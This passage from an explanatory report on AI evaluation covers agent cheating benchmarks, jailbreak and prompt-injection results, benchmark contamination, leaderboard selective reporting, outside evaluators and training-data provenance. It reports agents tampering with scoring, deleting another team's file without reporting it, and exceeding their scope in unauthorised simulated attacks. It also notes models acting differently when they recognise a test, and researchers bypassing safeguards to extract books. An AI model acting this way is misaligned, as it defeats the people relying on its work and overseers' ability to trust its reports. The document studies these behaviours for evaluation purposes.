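Real conversations may also differ from the test. Customers write in other languages, talk for hours and paste in documents that testers didn't anticipate. When one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it, so a flaw that random testing would almost never hit can cause thousands of failures. Attackers can also keep trying. In a competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, only 2.8% of attempts to break models' safeguards succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded at least once.

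Tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Testers often write scenarios to provoke a failure, and a model that fails 5% of those may fail far less often with real users. To forecast the failure rate in ordinary use from a test result, testers need to know how common the test situations are among real users, and they seldom have that information before release.

### How often do agents cheat?

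The Gray Swan tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

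GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaps this large on the same scenarios are good evidence that the models differ, and someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised should take them seriously.

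Small differences are harder to interpret because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembles that one scenario, but a good choice for most others. Results for each scenario would distinguish the two models, just as the pharmacy needs separate scores for English and Swahili.

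Cheating rates can vary widely with the scenarios tested. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, but its rate was 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, and the next lowest was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5's two rates depend on the temptations in each test and on what counts as cheating, so neither measures how often it will cheat in ordinary jobs. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing an agent to do its own work can sometimes limit cheating.

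A good result on one safety test does not guarantee a good result on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a far higher cheating rate than the leading models, but two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model processes. Within 15 attacks, the attackers succeeded against these two models only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

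### What an engineer can learn from a developer's safety results

If a pharmacy builds an assistant on Anthropic's model without the safety instructions that claude.ai adds, the claude.ai results in Anthropic's September 2026 system card are probably too optimistic for that assistant. The pharmacy's engineer should write similar instructions and test the assistant with them in place.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are useful for comparing it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement.

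The failure rate in a product will probably be lower than 8.5%, because most customers never attempt a jailbreak and OpenAI has other protections around the model, including stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. But a determined attacker will try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Attempts are not really independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why an engineer should also ask what happens to an account after the first few refusals.

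OpenAI also tested whether its models exceed their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, and 0.0% for Astra. The 0.0% should be reported with the number of runs, because even 100 clean runs would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct, because the scenarios were different.

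Neither scenario closely resembles a pharmacy, but the engineer can still learn from them that a model may stay within bounds in one setting and overstep in another. That is a reason to limit what the assistant can access and to log its actions. The engineer could also easily test the pharmacy's own concern by putting some unopenable leaflet files in the refill requests and counting how often the assistant ticks "leaflet checked" anyway.

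## When do published evaluation results mislead their readers?

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer is choosing between two models, and one has a four-point lead on a benchmark that both developers report. The lead may reflect ability, but the leading model may also have seen the answers during training, its developer may have published the best of many results, or the two developers may have run the test differently. Some of the questions may also be wrong. The engineer needs information beyond the scores to tell which of these explains the lead.

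### Answers in the training data

Train-test overlap is the share of test material that was also in the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many benchmarks consist of the same kind of material, so a model can sometimes succeed by recall. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without recall and has memorised the answers to one task in ten, it will score 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%. Memorisation alone could produce the engineer's four-point gap between two equally able models.

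The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python projects, and the programmers' original fixes are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the solution and spent 15 turns trying to get the other model to reveal details of the task from memory. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

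Recall can also help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by writing new tasks and keeping them private. For public tasks, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. If the engineer's two models are four points apart on all the tasks but tied on the clean ones, the lead probably came from overlap. Passing a leakage check does not rule out overlap, because a model may have learned from a solution it cannot recite.

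### Faulty questions and marking

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the overlap and partly because many of the tasks were faulty. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail the description did not specify. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

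The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the 59.4% fault rate to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only tasks that its model struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and faults are probably rarer among the tasks outside the audit. Even 16% is a serious problem, because a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Faulty tasks could therefore have caused most of the remaining failures, and a score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

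OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the full benchmark, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

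Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, while others test so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If every broken task had rejected all correct solutions, no model could have scored much above 70% by solving tasks properly, so the models must have passed a good number of broken tasks. An audit that looks only at failures, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did, is unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, so auditors also need to check a sample of the successes.

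Faults like these can change a ranking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's change history. After the firm substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

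### The best of many entries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

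Reporting only the highest score from several versions of a model raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, and the highest is likely to be one where the error was favourable. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with margins of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

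If those are 95% margins, the random error has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of several identical entries would then exceed the model's true score by the following amounts, on average:

| Identical entries | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | about 6 points |
| 10 | about 16 points |
| 27 | about 21 points |

The gain can be larger when the versions differ, and part of it is real because the developer has picked a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

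LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard low scores benefits from that noise, so the reply does not answer the objection. LMArena also says that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, capacity permitting. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had done so in the months they studied. However, they did not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Most of them also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

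Under the leaderboard's rules of April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ (Arena, 2026). This prevents a developer from advertising one model's score and selling another. Preventing developers from publishing only the best of several private scores would require publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Publishing even just the number of private entries would help, because readers could then discount the result.

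### The same benchmark under different settings

Two companies can report results on the same benchmark after running it differently. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that developers often use different tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning. The documents may include these details, but they can be hard to find because the system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words.

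Small differences in which tasks are run can change a model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the organisation runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%, but if it fails all 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, the same answers score 82.6% on Epoch AI's version. Epoch AI also made major changes to the software around the model in February 2026, so its own scores from before and after the changes are not directly comparable either.

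Organisations that test the same model often report different scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, or 52%, the scores differed by more than 5%. The calculation ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks. Still, the engineer's four-point lead is smaller than the gap often found between two reports on a single model.

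Testing every model with the same set-up removes most of this problem. In February 2026, the maintainers of SWE-bench ran the current models on the same tasks with the same simple agent software (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model may still do better with software that its own developer has tuned for it, so an engineer who plans to use that software should also look at results obtained with it.

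### A test that measures something else

A benchmark can have sound questions, no leaks and consistent settings and still not measure what its name suggests. Such a benchmark lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. For example, some models scored a perfect 0 on the BBQ bias test because they did not answer the questions.

Singh and colleagues found a less obvious case when they trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. A reader who took ArenaHard as a measure of general quality would conclude that the model had become far better, when it had mostly become better at answering Arena-style prompts.

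Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that its model can advise patients and cites a high score on a medical licensing exam. The exam tests whether the model can choose the right option when someone else has written up the case. A patient may leave out an important fact, such as a pregnancy, and the model would have to ask about it. To support the claim, the developer would need evidence that models with better exam scores also give better advice in real conversations.

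Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could therefore appear harmless in an evaluation but act harmfully once in use.

### What a report has to contain

To interpret a result, an outsider needs to know at least the following:

- which version of the model the testers used, and with which safeguards
- what ability the test is meant to measure, and why success on these tasks is evidence of it
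- which tasks they ran, and what they found when they checked them for errors and overlap
- the prompt, the tools, the limits on time or steps, and the number of attempts
- how they scored the answers, and how uncertain the result is
- how many other versions or settings they tried and did not report
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and how much access and time they had

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of three similarly named formats for reporting evaluations. The card covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work, along with justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each point. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection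 and payment. These scores measure how fully a report covers each point, so a bad evaluation could score well if it was well documented.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter document, which a developer fills in at release and displays wherever people can get the model. The sample card, for a small open model, OLMo 2, lists one language (English), nine capability benchmarks and one safety benchmark, with the metric and prompting method for each. A pharmacist in Kenya could see at a glance that the card has no Swahili results. But developers choose which benchmarks to run, and the card does not require them to list the results they left out.

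Evaluation Cards, which appeared in June 2026, use software to collect published results from leaderboards and other sources, so nobody has to fill in a new form. The software also matches different names for the same model or benchmark and adds warnings about missing or conflicting information. For example, a reader without technical training might see a plain statement that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

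| | Audit Cards | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Whoever writes the evaluation report | The model's developer | Software, from published sources |
| Most useful for | Judging how far to trust an audit | Seeing quickly what a developer tested | Comparing reports from many sources |
| Main weakness | Evaluators may have to keep details confidential | The developer chooses the benchmarks | It cannot recover what nobody published |

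Reuel and colleagues have applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacks at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Settings are missing most often in developers' own reports. Half of the benchmarks have at most 10.7% of the documentation that the format specifies. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party has reported results, so readers usually have no second result to check against.

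Some of these settings may have been reported in a paper or system card but left out when a leaderboard copied the score. The true figures would then be lower, but a reader who has only the leaderboard would still lack the settings. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and very large models, so it is a weaker guide to reporting for other languages and smaller models.

### Outside evaluators

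An outside evaluator can rerun a test, look for faults and report results that a developer would prefer to leave out. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with independent evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies still largely set the terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outsiders often have limited time, information and access to the model, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

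A failure to find a dangerous ability proves less when evaluators have less time to look for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, but it received four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

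Developers want to keep their models confidential, and evaluators want to keep their questions confidential because a test loses much of its value once a developer can train on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect both. However, readers cannot inspect private questions for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in public ones. A trusted reviewer could inspect them on the public's behalf and publish the error rate.

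Some evaluators are now getting much closer access. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that the press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. More generally, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

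Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it gets free use of their products, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and has employees with close personal ties to people who work at those companies. Disclosure is useful even when a conflict remains, because readers can take the conflict into account.

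Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. Access gives evaluators a chance to collect evidence, but they also need time to test, a say in which questions to ask, and permission to publish what they find. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and then announces only that its safety practices are sound, readers learn almost nothing. A few pages giving the model version, tests, failures and open questions would be far more useful, even from an evaluator with less access.

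### Are flawed tests better than none?

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts that evaluations can mislead in many of these ways but argues that ignoring them is worse, because policymakers have to make decisions about AI and without evaluations would often make them without evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

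Manheim's argument works best when the flaws are small compared with the difference that matters to the reader. SWE-bench Verified had faulty tasks from the start, but OpenAI thinks it was a strong signal of progress early on. If one model solves 30% of the tasks and another solves 70%, faults in 16% of them cannot explain the gap. Once the leading models all scored around 80%, the share of faulty tasks was larger than the differences between their scores, and memorisation was also affecting the results.

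The argument is weaker when the flaws favour one option without readers knowing. A benchmark that gives every model the same faulty questions may still rank them correctly, but overlap and selective reporting can put the wrong model first. A flawed result can also discourage people from looking for a better one. Manheim adds that a result has value only if it can change what someone does, so companies and regulators should have a clear framework for acting on results.

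The pharmacy's engineer can reasonably use published scores to cut a list of 20 models to three, since an error of a few points would rarely exclude a model much better than the others. The engineer should then test those three on the pharmacy's own English and Swahili questions, which no developer has seen. If the engineer skips that test and picks the model with the four-point lead, the pharmacy may be worse off than if no one had published a score.

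## How much can testing a model reveal about where its training data came from?

The pharmacy can use its own questions to find out which of its three remaining models answers best in Swahili, but not where the developers got the Swahili text they trained on. A developer may have licensed it from a newspaper, copied it from public websites or taken it from pirated books. Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. This record matters to writers who want to be paid and to companies that don't want to build on a model that is the subject of a lawsuit.

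### Why scores cannot settle the terms

There is a simple argument that no evaluation of a model's behaviour can supply this record:

1. The training text and the training procedure determine how a model behaves, apart from some randomness in training.
2. The contract or receipt for a text is not part of the text. A novel has the same words whether the developer licensed it, bought a copy or pirated it.
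3. Two models trained on the same words in the same way will therefore behave alike, whatever their developers paid.
4. A score depends only on how the model behaves under the test conditions, so no score can establish consent, payment or lawful acquisition.

The terms on which a developer obtains text affect which text it gets. A developer that refuses to use unlicensed books may end up with a model that knows less about novels, and a pirated file may contain scanning errors that a publisher's file lacks. These differences are at best clues to where the training data came from, because a model can be bad at novels for many reasons and developers often clean their text before training.

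Models also leak traces of their training text, which is a more serious challenge to the argument. If a novelist can get a model to reproduce her book, she has evidence that the book's text was in the training data.

### Getting a model to recite a book

Memorisation extraction means trying to make a model reproduce text from its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried this with 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They took a passage of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters until the end of the book.

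They counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). To check the method, they ran it on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion. A passage that meets the threshold is therefore very good evidence that the model trained on those words.

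If a model fails to reproduce a book, that is poor evidence that the book was not in its training data. The three models below all trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both of these novels. The figures are the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
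|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, the developer of Llama, over its use of their books. Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but trying to extract its text from Llama would have given him almost nothing to show a court. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because copies and quotations of them appear in so many places. If so, this kind of test is least likely to help the writers who have the least money for lawyers.

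Commercial products have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four products from 2025. They recovered 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without needing to bypass any safeguards. After bypassing the safeguards on the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

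Even when a model recites a text perfectly, this does not show which copy its developer used. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced several passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages were famous quotations that appear in the book, including some from the King James Bible, and the model had almost certainly learned them from other sources.

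A tester might be able to identify which copy of a book a model was trained on if the model reproduces text distinctive to that copy. The Books3 file of George Orwell's *1984*, for example, has an editor's foreword and an appendix that many other editions lack. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the whole novel, but not the foreword or appendix that could have pointed to this pirated file.

### Testing whether a text was in the training set

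Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training set, without requiring the model to recite anything. It usually measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't. Strong versions compare the model with reference models, some trained with the text and some without.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small models to find out how well a test can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They report AUC, the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training set than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC always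 stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it with two passes over half the data, so repetition makes texts easier to detect.

A test with an AUC of 0.7 would not help the novelist much. If the scores for used and unused texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts would catch only about 18% of used ones. If she thinks there is an even chance that the developer used her book, a flag should raise her estimate to about 79%, but the test probably wouldn't flag her book even if the developer had used it.

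Some earlier work reported AUCs of around 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of those tests used text written after the model was trained as their examples of text it had not seen, so the methods may have been detecting newer topics and phrasing instead of whether a text was in the training data. Most outsiders could not use Hayes and colleagues' own method either, because it requires training many models similar to the one being tested, and outsiders don't know what data its developer used.

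*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the signal showing whether a text was in the training data gets weaker as developers train bigger models on more data with fewer repeats. Researchers have responded by pooling weak signals across a whole dataset, which might help a publisher with thousands of titles more than an author with two. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes another method but still describes these signals as difficult to isolate in large models.

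Extraction and membership inference can both indicate that a text was in the training data, but evidence of the terms on which the developer obtained it has to come from elsewhere. A novelist who finds that a model recites her book can reasonably conclude that the developer had no permission from her or her publisher if she also knows from her contracts that neither of them licensed it. In a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, a German court found that memorised text inside a model and text extracted from it can both be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. A model test can be strong evidence where the law treats the copy itself as the wrong, but it is much weaker evidence where the outcome depends on how the developer got the text.

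### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company had obtained their books. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3 and two larger collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024, it began buying millions of print books, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

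Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each scan replaced the paper copy, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent company library was not.

The case is close to the example of two identical models in the argument above. Anthropic had bought and scanned all nine books at issue, and had also pirated six of them. It held four pirated copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief* and at least one scan of a copy it had bought. The pirated and scanned copies had the same words, and the author had not given permission for either, but the legal result was different for each.

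Evidence of memorisation would not have changed this. Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that the models underlying Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had memorised their books almost word for word, and he still found the training lawful and the pirated library unlawful. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if infringing copies had reached users.

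The facts that decided the case came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The evidence included internal messages, the catalogues that Anthropic had downloaded with the pirated books, and testimony from the employee in charge of buying print books. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". According to the court's *Order on Class Certification*, a co-founder responded to the arrival of PiLiMi with "[J]ust in time!" Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) states that the lawsuit made the downloads public for the first time. The firm represented the authors and has an interest in making that claim, but people had been able to use Claude for more than a year before the authors sued.

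Discovery left gaps in the record. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing which data it had used to train which models, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Judge Alsup ruled. He held the gaps against Anthropic because the company had to prove that its use was fair.

No test of a model can identify books that its developer downloaded but never used. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The case covered books that Anthropic had downloaded whether or not it trained on them, according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the payment covers more than 482,000 books at about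 $3,000 each. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

ABC News also reports that Anthropic used the pirated books to train Claude. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. The fair-use order found that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both collections. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. Outsiders cannot check the company's statement by testing Claude. The Harry Potter text that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have come from a scanned copy, Books3 (which the statement does not mention), or copies elsewhere on the web.

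Company records have errors too. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) calculated that LibGen's known error rate, about one in 400, would mean about 17,500 misidentified books among seven million. Judge Alsup left Books3 out of the class because its poorer records made titles and authors too hard to identify. The final list also has far fewer entries than there were downloads because it leaves out duplicates and books that were not registered for copyright in time, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. A writer whose book is missing from the list therefore cannot conclude that Anthropic never had it.

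### Inspecting the data

A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to find out what is in a dataset, but anyone can inspect a dataset that its developer has published. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It lists more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers trained image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it.

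By mid-2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that people were using such generators to make sexual images of children. This did not establish that the training data contained real abuse images, because a model can combine things it has learned separately, such as what children look like and what adult pornography looks like. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Observatory settled the question by comparing the dataset's entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He found more than 3,200 suspected cases, and child-protection organisations and other outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them.

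LAION withdrew the dataset at once. With help from child-protection groups, it removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Models already trained on the old version were harder to deal with because copies were in circulation. Thiel could do the audit only because LAION had published its list of links. A company that trained on the same images but kept its data secret would not have faced such an audit, which gives developers an unfortunate reason to prefer secrecy.

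Inspecting a dataset's contents still doesn't reveal its licence terms. Someone has to trace the dataset back to its sources to find them, as the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has done on a large scale. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 public text datasets. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licence information was wrong. A developer that relied on those sites in good faith could easily have broken the terms.

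The group's second audit, in 2024, examined the rules that some 14,000 websites set for automated data collection. Within a year, sites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. A developer that copied a newspaper's articles in 2022 may have broken no rule posted at the time, even if copying them in 2024 meant ignoring an explicit refusal. An auditor needs the date of collection to tell these cases apart, and a model's answers won't provide it.

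Audits like these can cover only public datasets. For other datasets, readers depend on the developer's documentation, such as the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. It asks companies for the five main sources of each kind of data (public, licensed, user-generated, newly written by people, and synthetic) and for details such as what they paid for licences. An auditor or a court could check answers this specific.

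### Why developers withhold the information

Developers have at least three reasons for keeping quiet about their data.

A developer that lists the books it trained on also identifies possible plaintiffs. Anthropic's dispute over its spreadsheet shows how much such a record can matter in a lawsuit. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers give this kind of disclosure low priority unless it helps them sell a product or comply with a rule.

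OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. The choice of data does have commercial value. Anthropic's engineers repeatedly trained models on different selections of books to find out which mixture worked best, and a rival who knew the answer could skip those experiments.

Training data can include personal details that people posted years ago or typed into a chatbot. Publishing the data would expose those people again. In LAION's case, readers could also use the published list to find illegal images.

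Competition and privacy are good reasons not to publish the full text or exact mixture of the training data. They are much weaker reasons for refusing to say whether a developer licensed its books, when it copied the web, or whether it used a known pirate library. An auditor could check contracts and download records in confidence and publish only the conclusions. Fear of litigation is harder to address, because the information that would hurt the developer is often what writers need. Developers are unlikely to disclose it unless the law requires them to.

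Authors can search the Anthropic settlement's list of books by name, title or ISBN, but the administrator does not publish the full list. A developer could offer the same practical compromise for its training data. The novelist could then look up her own books without seeing anyone else's, and the developer would not have to reveal the mixture of data it used. She would still have to trust the developer that the list was complete.

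## What do evaluations leave out about the people who do the data work?

Developers get training data from books and websites, but they also pay people to write, label and judge material for their models. Evaluations depend on this data work too, because people write many of the test questions and mark many of the answers. If the pharmacy pays Swahili speakers to write more test questions, it is buying data work too.

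### What data workers do

Suppose a developer wants its model to answer health questions well. It might pay for several kinds of work:

- **Writing examples.** A nurse writes good answers to typical questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
- **Labelling.** Workers tag texts by language or topic, or mark which ones contain medical advice.
- **Ranking answers.** A worker sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
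- **Moderating disturbing material.** Workers read descriptions of abuse or self-harm and label them so that a filter can learn to recognise them.
- **Attacking the model.** Workers try to provoke harmful or false answers, which is known as red-teaming.
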